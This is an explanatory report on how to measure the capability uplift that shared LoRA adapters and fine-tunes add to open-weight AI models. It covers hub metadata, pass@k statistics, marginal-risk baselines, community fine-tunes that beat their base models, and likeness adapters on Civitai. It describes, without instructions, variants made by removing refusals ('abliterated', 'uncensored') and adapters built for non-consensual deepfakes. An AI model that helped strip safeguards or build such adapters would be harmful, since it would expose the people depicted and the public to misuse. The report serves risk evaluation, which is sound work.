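# Measuring the capabilities that shared adapters and fine-tunes add to open-weight AI models

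## Adapters, model hubs and the meaning of capability uplift

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Its developer usually tests it before release and publishes the results. Other people then train it further on data they choose, remove its safeguards, merge it with other models and upload the new versions to public sites, where others download them and change them again. A modified version (a variant) may readily do something that the version the developer tested (the base model) rarely does, refuses to do or cannot do. Testing only the base model can therefore understate what the release makes possible.

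Developers can withdraw a faulty version of a closed model, but not of a model whose weights they have published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that had over 3 million monthly downloads when the paper was written. Copies stay on other people's machines, and nobody can centrally monitor how they are used. The paper also points to thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

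### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

A neural network stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes on the result. Training adjusts the matrix entries a little at a time until the outputs resemble the training examples. Fine-tuning continues that process on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who trains an image model further on pictures of cows to get better pictures of livestock.

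Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so each new version is as large as the original. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model of 2020, takes up 350 gigabytes, and so does every fully fine-tuned copy. Training needs even more memory, because Adam, a standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter it adjusts. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the requirement for GPT-3 at 1.2 terabytes.

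Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves W untouched and learns a correction to it. They started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, so that a few numbers can express it. In symbols:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is a matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The trainer picks the rank r, which is a small whole number. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing it by r avoids much of the retuning otherwise needed when the trainer tries another rank. W′ is the matrix that the adapted model effectively uses.

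Before training, the trainer fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. For each training example, an adapted layer computes Wx and (α/r)BAx and adds them. The training program compares the model's final output with the desired one and adjusts only A and B. At the end, the trainer saves the A and B of every adapted layer in one file, which is the adapter.

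*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of adapter parameters for each matrix as the rank times the total number of inputs and outputs. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, an ordinary size in a language model, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, so the trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.78% as many. At two bytes per number, that is about a quarter of a megabyte instead of 34 megabytes. However, the correction can move the layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 4096. This is enough for many purposes, and Hu and colleagues found quality on a par with full fine-tuning on the models they tried.

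For GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter applied to only two of the matrices in each layer came to 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the full model, and training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. One base model and a hundred such adapters fit in 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. Image models are smaller, and adapting them takes fewer resources. Hawkins and colleagues report that training an adapter to generate images of a particular person can take as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes, which a good home computer can handle.

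Because the correction is added to the weights, users can also stack adapters. They can add B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ to the same W, scale either one up or down, subtract it again, or merge it permanently into the weights so that the model runs no slower than before. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge et al., 2024) devotes one of its main categories to methods that mix several adapters so that a model generalizes across tasks. Mixing sometimes fails because adapters can interfere with each other. But an evaluator can't test every combination, since a thousand adapters for one base model make 499,500 pairs, even at fixed strengths.

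### What a model hub records

Users exchange these files on model hubs such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for text, images, sound and much else, and Civitai, which specializes in image generation. In autumn 2026 Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on the hub's own mid-2026 report, 85.6% of the hub's models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of all its models accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The number of harmful variants on a hub is therefore a poor guide to how many people use them.

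Civitai's *Models* documentation shows that the site stores each upload's type (a full model, a LoRA adapter or one of several others), uploader's name, tags, and counts of downloads and likes. Each version also has a stated base model, a file size and hashes, which are short fingerprints that let anyone recognize the identical file elsewhere. Visitors can search for LoRA adapters that fit a particular base model and sort them by downloads. They can also limit the search to models that run on Civitai's servers, so they don't need a graphics card or any software.

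On Hugging Face, the corresponding information is in a model card, a text file that the uploader writes. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide invites uploaders to name the base model. The hub then infers whether the upload is an adapter, a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized version (the same model stored with less precise numbers so that it runs on smaller machines), but the uploader can override this.

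So the record depends largely on what the uploader reports. An uploader who leaves the base model blank or chooses an innocuous tag breaks the link to the parent model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) faced this problem in classifying Hugging Face models by hand, and its instructions send annotators to the card, the repository or an accompanying paper to find the parent. Family trees like those in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analyzes 1.86 million models, can be only as complete as these links. Counts differ even for one well-known family, Qwen, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, while Fortune (2026) reported a figure of more than 300,000 that Alibaba gave in the same summer.

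Download counts also need careful interpretation. Hugging Face counts requests to certain files and collects no information from the user, according to its *Models Download Stats* page. A server that fetches a model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, but copies that people pass to each other aren't counted. Civitai's public list omits models that the site has taken down, so a researcher who counts today misses them. Tags and names are still often the best evidence available. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, found their sample of Civitai adapters depicting real people by collecting everything that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity".

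### Four things that "uplift" can mean

**New knowledge or skill.** The plainest case is a variant that does something the base model cannot do in any number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code to make Codex, then tested both on 164 hand-written programming problems, counting a problem as solved if the program passed a set of automatic tests. The GPT models solved close to none, even with 100 attempts at each problem. Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt. Its training used 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), far more than a hobbyist could afford, so the result shows that fine-tuning can add a skill but not whether it can do so cheaply.

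Narrower additions need little training data. An adapter trained on 20 photographs of a private person supplies a face that the base model never learned. Adapters that depict real people and those made for child sexual abuse imagery are both examples of capability uplift in this sense.

**Greater reliability.** A base model may have the ability and show it only now and then. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

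pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance of success on each try, p, is 2%, its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% over 10 tries and 87% over 100. An evaluator who tries it five times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. A finding that the base model cannot do a task may therefore mean only that it does the task unreliably.

Fine-tuning that raises p from 2% to 20% increases the chance of at least one success by 18 percentage points on a single try, 71 points over 10 tries and 13 over 100. All three figures describe the same improvement, so a claim of uplift means little unless the evaluator gives the number of tries.

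To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the 200 include at least one correct answer. Putting the measured success rate into the formula above underestimates pass@k on average. With 4 correct answers in 200 and k = 100, it gives 87%, while Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 94%.

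The formula holds for one task at a time. If every problem were equally hard, Codex's average success rate of 28.8% would imply near-certain success within 100 tries. Chen and colleagues measured 70.2%, because some problems were easy for the model and others almost impossible. The tries must also be separate draws from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains this condition in criticizing work that counts the test cases of a single program as separate attempts. A person's tries are not independent either if the first failure uses up scarce materials.

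A user who samples many answers also has to recognize a correct one. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct functions, and for 77.5% of the problems at least one of 100 samples from this version was correct. When they used the model's confidence to select a single sample, the figure was 44.5%. Code is easy to check with automatic tests. Where a check takes weeks of laboratory work, or the user cannot judge the answer, success on the first try matters far more, and so does any fine-tuning that improves it. When community fine-tunes outscore their base models on benchmarks, the gain mixes reliability with new skill, and a score from one attempt per question cannot separate the two.

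**Removal of refusals.** In this case, the base model already has the relevant knowledge but refuses to provide it. The observed success rate is the share of requests the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are correct. A model that answers 5% of harmful requests and gets 40% of those answers right scores 2%. Removing its refusals without changing its knowledge raises the score twentyfold, to 40%. More tries do not always reveal the hidden ability, because a model that refuses every time has a success probability of p = 0 on each try. Evaluators can distinguish removed refusals from added knowledge by recording refusals separately from wrong answers, or by asking harmless questions that require the same knowledge.

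Such variants are popular. On Hugging Face's trending list in autumn 2026, three models near the top had "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a word for one refusal-removing technique) in their names, and one of them, a modified Qwen image model, had 2.18 million downloads. The modified copies of GLM-5.3, a language model with strong cyber skills, mainly illustrate this meaning. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss combined refusal removal with an attempt to add skill. The company called this malicious fine-tuning, which means training a model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Studies of the effort needed to unlock or restore a capability cover both removing refusals and the harder job of teaching a model what its developer tried to keep out of it.

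**Easier access.** The last change is in who can get a result, though the best achievable result may stay the same. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes this change for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People skilled with Photoshop have long been able to fake these images, but a shared model fine-tuned for the purpose lets non-experts do it much more easily. A test that looks only at image quality misses most of the effect, because the model gives beginners an ability they lacked, while it only saves experts some time. To measure access, an evaluator has to observe people of different skill levels, or at least count the steps, hours and money that a task takes them. Hubs also affected access when they restricted likeness adapters, since removing a listing makes a file harder to find but doesn't change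 what existing copies can do.

### Uplift as a difference between two conditions

Capability uplift is the gain in what a person can do with a variant over what the same person can do with the base model. It is the result of a subtraction, and the term subtracted deserves as much attention as the variant's own score. Many writers also use "uplift" for gains over something other than the base model, such as a web search. Suppose that beginners complete 50% of a set of tasks with a certain variant. With invented figures, the gain might look like this:

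| Comparison condition | Success without the variant | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 5% | 45 points |
| Base model, plain request | 20% | 30 points |
| Base model, best prompting and tools | 42% | 8 points |
| Best rival model available | 48% | 2 points |

The 30-point figure is right for a casual user who would never have worked hard on a prompt, but it overstates what training added, because anyone willing to make the effort could have got 22 of those points from the base model. People who build a variant have usually spent days on it and may give the base model one plain request, so the gap they measure includes the difference in effort. A fair comparison tests both models with the same people, time, tools and number of tries, and with comparable work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

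The top and bottom rows help answer a different question, whether the variant lets people do anything they could not already do by other means. A developer deciding on a release also needs that answer, and comparing the variant with its base model does not provide it, because a variant can be far more capable than its base model and still less capable than tools anyone can get.

### Marginal risk

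Kapoor and colleagues based their analysis of open-weight models on that second question. They define marginal risk as how much these models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. The idea predates their paper. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, credits an earlier policy brief with recommending it for open models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, trace similar reasoning to nuclear energy and to European transport rules, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Kapoor and colleagues contributed a procedure, which later work on open-weight models has adopted.

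The framework for assessing marginal risk has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show a marginal risk.

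Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for intimate images made without consent, because fine-tuning makes images of specific people possible, the shared models are easy to use and run on a laptop or phone, and real cases had already done demonstrable harm. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had good tools, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That second judgment dates from February 2024 and explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, so it needs checking before it is applied to later models.

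The choice of baseline is contentious. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, and AI companies have used that latitude. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, refer in their safety policies to risk relative to competitors' models. A company may then relax its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that developers often leave unspecified: a world without modern AI systems, and a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the second, ten successive releases could each add 3 points to some measure of danger and be judged negligible, yet together add 30. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same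 concern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparison with every available model, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread.

The objection is especially strong for open weights, because nobody can recall a dangerous variant once it is in circulation, so a baseline that includes it can only rise. But always measuring against a world without AI would count the same harm again with every new release, and would attribute to a weak model what a stronger one had long made possible. Reporting uplift against both baselines avoids having to choose, but requires more testing.

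*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also holds that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm can follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards. A copy of a mediocre model with its refusals removed can show very large uplift over its base model but add no marginal risk, if better models without refusals are already on the hub. Conversely, when the base model is ahead of everything else that people can download, a fine-tune that improves it only slightly has little uplift, but almost everything it can do beyond the older tools counts as marginal risk.

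## Community fine-tunes that outperform their base models

The most direct evidence of how much uploaders add to a base model comes from ordinary skills such as school mathematics, Python programming and general knowledge. The tests are public, a computer can mark the answers, and model hubs hold hundreds of variants of the same base model. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested 2,026 variants from Hugging Face. In all four model families tested, at least one little-used variant outscored the version that nearly everyone downloads. Some of these gains are large and real, others could be due to chance, and the most striking one is probably inflated.

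### Model family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* arranges 1.86 million models into family trees that link each variant to the model it was made from. One tree of moderate size starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and has 147 members over five generations. Of Granite's 18 direct descendants, 13 are quantized copies, which add no ability, and five are fine-tunes. The other 128 members all descend from two of those fine-tunes. An evaluator who tested only Granite's direct fine-tunes would miss most of what people built from it.

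The ten largest model families grew slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, so most variants don't exist yet when a developer tests a model for release. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, has the most direct descendants.

A third of the models have no model card, the median card is 238 words long, and cards tend to get shorter with each generation. The study also compared metadata such as licence, language and task, and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Many uploaders evidently make the same changes. But metadata doesn't measure capabilities, so anyone who wants to know what a variant can do generally has to run it.

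### Testing 2,026 variants

Kahana and colleagues chose four popular language models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they aimed to collect 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters, in each case the 300 most popular and 100 chosen at random. Many files were incomplete or would not run, leaving 280 to 650 variants per family. The sample leans towards popular models, so it is weak evidence about the enormous number of uploads that almost nobody has tried.

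Kahana and colleagues took their 2,500 test questions from *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024), a collection built to study software that sends each question to the cheapest model able to answer it. They drew about 500 questions from each of five tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, and MBPP of short Python tasks. The other three are multiple-choice or short-answer tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. Each model answered every question once with its system prompt (the standing instructions that some models come with) and once without, and the researchers kept the better of the two scores on each test.

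To count as a "hidden gem", a variant had to be outside the top 1% of its family by downloads, inside the top 1% by score, and better than every model in the popular group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the popular version, then for the best gem, which is usually a different variant in each column.

| Family | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
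| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.5 → 89.0 | 68.6 → 73.3 | 71.6 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7 → 92.1 | 80.9 → 82.1 | 78.3 → 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6 → 80.7 | 47.0 → 58.8 | 55.6 → 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 → 96.0 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 71.3 → 74.7 |

The gains depend heavily on how good the popular version already was. Mistral 7B, the oldest of the four, got two in five mathematics problems right, and its best variant got twice as many. Qwen2.5 7B left little room for improvement. The names of two Mistral variants that outperformed it include "claude-3-5-sonnet" and "gpt-4o-mini", which suggests that their makers trained them on answers from those stronger models.

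Only about 185 of the 2,026 variants beat the best official version in their family over all five tests. A variant picked at random averaged 60.1% in the Llama family, 11 points below the official version, and in the Qwen2.5 7B family it was 18 points below. A typical fine-tune makes a model worse at general tasks, perhaps because its maker wanted it for something else. An average over all variants would therefore show negative uplift even in the families where Kahana and colleagues found variants that beat the official version, and for a risk assessment the best variants matter more than the average.

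The test conditions also favoured some variants for reasons unrelated to skill. Kahana and colleagues cut off mathematics and programming answers after 512 tokens and shorter kinds of answer after 50. A model that reasons at length before it answers loses points under such a limit, so a variant can gain by being brief. The researchers didn't look for the best prompt for the base model either, so a user might close part of the gap by prompting it better.

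### Finding the best variant with fewer questions

Running all 617 Llama variants on all 2,500 questions requires about 1.5 million answers, and Hugging Face has thousands of model families. Kahana and colleagues treated the search for the best variant as a multi-armed bandit problem, a standard statistics problem in which a gambler must find the best of many slot machines with a limited number of coins. Here each variant is a machine, and asking it a question uses one coin.

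The search modifies sequential halving, a known method that gives every candidate a few questions, drops the worse half, gives the survivors more questions, and repeats until one is left. In the modified version, all the candidates in a round answer the same questions, so none gets ahead by drawing an easy set. The first cut is also much harsher, leaving 100 candidates whatever the size of the family, because most uploads are so poor that a few questions are enough to rule them out. With an average budget of 50 questions per variant, every variant answers 30, the best 100 answer 75 each, and the number of questions each answers roughly doubles in each later round, up to 600.

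At that budget, the search found models with an average rank between 1.6th and 3.6th over 100 repetitions, depending on the family, compared with about 8th to 41st for ordinary sequential halving. The Llama search needs about 31,000 answers instead of 1.5 million. Even at 10 questions per variant, the method found models in every family that beat the official version.

Text search would have been nearly useless for finding the 24 gems, because 19 had no performance figures on their pages and three more reported only scores in Southeast Asian languages. Download counts did not help identify them either. But Kahana and colleagues' method requires a set of questions with known answers. Such sets are freely available for school mathematics, but someone searching for a dangerous skill would have to write one.

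### Why the best of many looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of many scores selects for luck as well as skill. Suppose that 2,000 variants all have the same true skill, 50%, and each answers 200 questions. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The highest of 2,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.4 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring variant will therefore score around 62% and look 12 points better than variants that are exactly as good. Using more questions reduces this illusory gain to 7.7 points with 500 questions and 3.4 with 2,500. Testing fewer variants helps much less, since the best of only 20 would still look 6.6 points better on 200 questions.

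Evaluators can correct for this by retesting the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. In this example, it would score about 50% the second time, and the apparent gain would disappear. An evaluator with 2,000 candidates might use 200 questions to pick the top 20, then test each of those on another 2,000 questions. The first stage requires 400,000 answers and the second only 40,000. Choosing the best of the 20 introduces a smaller bias of about 2 points, so the evaluator should test both the final winner and the base model on a third set of questions that nobody has used before.

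Real variants do differ in skill, so a retest usually shrinks a gain without erasing it. If true skills follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a variant's real advantage over the average is

observed advantage × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true skill among the variants and E is the square of the standard error. If true skills have a standard deviation of 3 points and the standard error is 3.5 points, the fraction is about 9/(9 + 12.5), or 0.42. A variant that scores 12 points above the average is then probably about 5 points better.

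Kahana and colleagues used the same questions to choose each gem and to report its score, so their gains need to be corrected for selection. For Llama mathematics, the standard error on 500 questions is 1.7 points. If all 617 variants were exactly as good as the official version, the best would still beat it by about 5 points through luck. The reported gain is 12.8 points, so luck can't explain all of it. Mistral's 40-point gain is even less likely to be due to luck alone.

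The programming gain in the Llama family is much weaker evidence. The best of the 617 models at Python, sdoh-llama-3-1-8b, beat the official version by 3.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Its name suggests a specialty unrelated to programming, since "sdoh" commonly stands for "social determinants of health". Even if only 40 variants were serious contenders, and all were equally good, the top scorer would come out some 4 or 5 points ahead by chance. The true figure is lower because related models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, but the 3.2-point gain still needs a retest before anyone relies on it, as does the 0.8-point overall gain in the Qwen2.5 7B family.

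### The mathematics gain in the Llama family

A retest is useless if the variant has seen the new questions in training. Searching a large hub makes this problem worse, because variants that have memorized the answers will tend to score highest. If 20 out of 2,000 variants had seen the test questions in training, one of them would probably come first. Some popular models have scored over 10% lower on unpublished problems written to resemble GSM8K than on GSM8K itself.

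Leakage probably explains part of the rise from 83.2% to 96.0%. Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, count 7,450 GSM8K problems in RouterBench after removing those that no model could solve. GSM8K's usual test set is far smaller. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (2025), for example, reports "over 1,000" test problems. Most of RouterBench's GSM8K problems must therefore come from GSM8K's training set. The winning variant is Nvidia's OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, whose training data Nvidia built partly from that set. This is normal practice, and Nvidia filtered out the test problems. But Kahana and colleagues drew their questions from RouterBench, so they probably tested the model largely on problems it had been trained on.

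Nvidia's model card, *OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B*, reports a GSM8K score of 91.7%, against 84.5% for Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Kahana and colleagues' test gives nearly the same score for the official model but a score 4.3 points higher for Nvidia's variant, as one would expect if the variant had been trained on the test questions. About 7 points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than the 13 points from their test.

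The improvement in mathematics is nonetheless real. On MATH, a harder test, the model card reports a rise from 51.9% to 67.8%, almost matching the 67.9% of Meta's official 70-billion-parameter model. On the AMC 2023 competition, the variant solved 16 of 40 problems and the smaller official model solved 9. On the still harder AIME 2024, the variant solved 3 of 30 instead of 2, a difference too small to be meaningful.

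Nvidia trained this fine-tune on 14 million problems and solutions, most of them written by a larger model. Its performance shows what a well-equipped company can add to an 8-billion-parameter model. That is a fair worst case for some threats, but a poor guide to what an individual can do in an evening.

### How much an adapter can add

An individual is more likely to train a LoRA adapter, which involves training far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Researchers have disagreed about how much is lost by doing this. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods in programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 question-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. The adapters learned less but preserved more of the model's existing abilities.

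In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated when adapters match full fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models both ways, using adapters of rank 1 to 512 and trying a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) for every setting. On small and medium-sized instruction-following and reasoning datasets, adapters of sufficient rank learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

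Their explanation is storage capacity. After long training, a neural network can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and memorizing ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on all layers has 0.70 billion parameters, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million. By this estimate, the rank-16 adapter could memorize about 88 million tokens, or about 65 million words, in a file of under 100 megabytes. Learning a general skill takes less space than memorizing the examples, so the real limit is higher. A few thousand specialist documents fit easily, while the 20 billion tokens in Frankle and colleagues' larger experiment are more than 200 times the estimate. An adapter trained on more data than it can store keeps learning, but less efficiently.

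Besides capacity, an adapter's performance depends on which layers it adapts and how it is trained. The original LoRA paper adapted only the attention matrices, which relate the words of a text to one another. Thinking Machines Lab got clearly better results by adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse even when a higher rank gave them the same number of parameters. Adapters also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning and worked less well with very large batches (many examples per training step). An evaluator who gets these settings wrong will train a weak adapter and may conclude that the base model is hard to improve.

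LoRA also saves computation. For a square weight matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how to change the matrix. LoRA replaces the last step with a smaller calculation for its two small matrices, for a total of 2N² + 6NR at rank R. With N = 4096 and R = 16, this is 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation for its free training software, explains how to reproduce the results, so this expertise is easy to find.

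Adapters need even less capacity for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. When a program marks each attempt right or wrong, the mark contains at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the marks contained at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, far more than enough to store that information, and it did as well as full fine-tuning. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 6 megabytes.

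### New ability or greater reliability

So little information may be enough because reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses methods it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

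The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, in one case by nearly 30 points, but the untrained models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. As training went on, single-attempt scores rose while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

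Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. In a hypothetical example, a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts before training. Training raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, so its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

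Many attempts also give a model more chances to reach the correct number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The untrained model had at least one attempt with sound reasoning throughout for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of automatic tests.

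They found a different result for distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger one. Distilled models solved problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts. The names of the two Mistral winners suggest that they were distilled, so their gains may include new ability. "Zero" in the names of the mathematics winners in both Qwen families probably refers to reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on worked examples, so those gains may be mostly reliability. Kahana and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so their results cannot distinguish new ability from greater reliability.

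Other researchers dispute the general conclusion. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) cites both Yue and colleagues and a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference whose title states the contrary view that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. A model may be able to do two steps separately but almost never chain them. Training that rewards the chain could then produce something that deserves to be called a new skill, even though the model could already do each step. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods of the time and suggest that training at larger scale, or on tasks with many rounds of interaction, might go further.

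The dispute is partly about when to call an ability absent rather than very rare. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%, so no finite test can separate the two. For misuse, this distinction matters less than how many attempts someone can make, since greater reliability helps most when that number is small.

### From ordinary skills to dangerous ones

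These results show that a model can score higher than its base model at the same size and running cost. On MATH, specialization raised an 8-billion-parameter model to the level of a general model almost nine times as large. Evaluators should therefore not treat a small model as safe just because it is weak in general. Misuse often requires only a narrow skill, and many people own hardware that can run a small specialized model.

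How well these gains carry over to dangerous skills depends on the training data and on how easy it is to check success. School mathematics has millions of worked examples and answers that a program can mark. Growing a pathogen has neither, and the important knowledge may never have been written down. Cyber skills are much closer to mathematics because a program can often test whether an attack works, and further training improved GLM-5.3's cyber skills. The gains in the table are therefore weak evidence about biological weapons but stronger evidence about hacking.

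Ordinary benchmarks also contain nothing that a model would refuse, so they cannot detect the removal of refusals. The best model for programming in the Qwen2.5 7B family is "abliterated", meaning it was modified to remove its refusals. It was built from Alibaba's own programming version, which is probably the main source of its skill. Its score shows that a model can lose its refusals and still program as well as the official release, but the score does not measure how it would respond to a harmful request.

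Some of the gains also add little marginal risk. The best mathematics variant of Qwen2.5 3B scored 89.0%, 5.5 points above the model's popular version. The official Qwen2.5 7B, which anyone could already download, scored 89.7%, so the variant adds almost nothing for users whose computers can run the larger model. Kahana and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning adds to the strongest open-weight models.

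## Adapters made to depict real people, 2022 to 2024

An image model can draw convincing human faces, but it can reliably draw a particular person only if that person appears often enough in its training data. An adapter can add a likeness the model lacks. By the end of 2024, users of Civitai had uploaded more than 30,000 models for depicting real people, the great majority of them women. No benchmark measures what these models add to the base model, so the evidence is mostly counts of uploads, tags and downloads.

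### What the base model lacks

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images of a person are needed to imitate that person's face with Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models from Stability AI. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they searched the training captions for each name and used face recognition to discard images that didn't show the person. They then generated 1,000 images of each person and scored how closely the faces matched those in the real photographs.

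People with few training images scored close to 0, so the model was in effect drawing someone else. In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, scores rose abruptly at 234 images for politicians and 364 for celebrities. In version 2.1, they rose at 369 and 527, respectively. These thresholds are approximate because Verma and colleagues compared different people instead of retraining the model with more or fewer photographs of the same person, which would have cost millions of dollars. They also assumed that every photograph contributes equally, but some contribute much less. The model drew one woman poorly despite 706 training images, possibly because only six showed her alone.

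Few private people have hundreds of public photographs captioned with their names, so the base model has almost no chance of producing a private person's likeness from a name.

An adapter ties a name or another chosen word to a face. It needs far fewer photographs than learning to draw faces from scratch would, because the base model can already draw faces and the adapter has to learn only how this one differs. A private person's face is new to the model, but for a film star with thousands of photographs in the training data, the adapter mostly makes the likeness more reliable.

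### Models tagged "Celebrity"

To study such variants, Hawkins and colleagues collected the metadata of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", hand-labelled a sample of variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, and examined both hubs' rules and the training advice that users share. They call any variant meant to depict an identifiable person a deepfake model, whether or not it is sexual.

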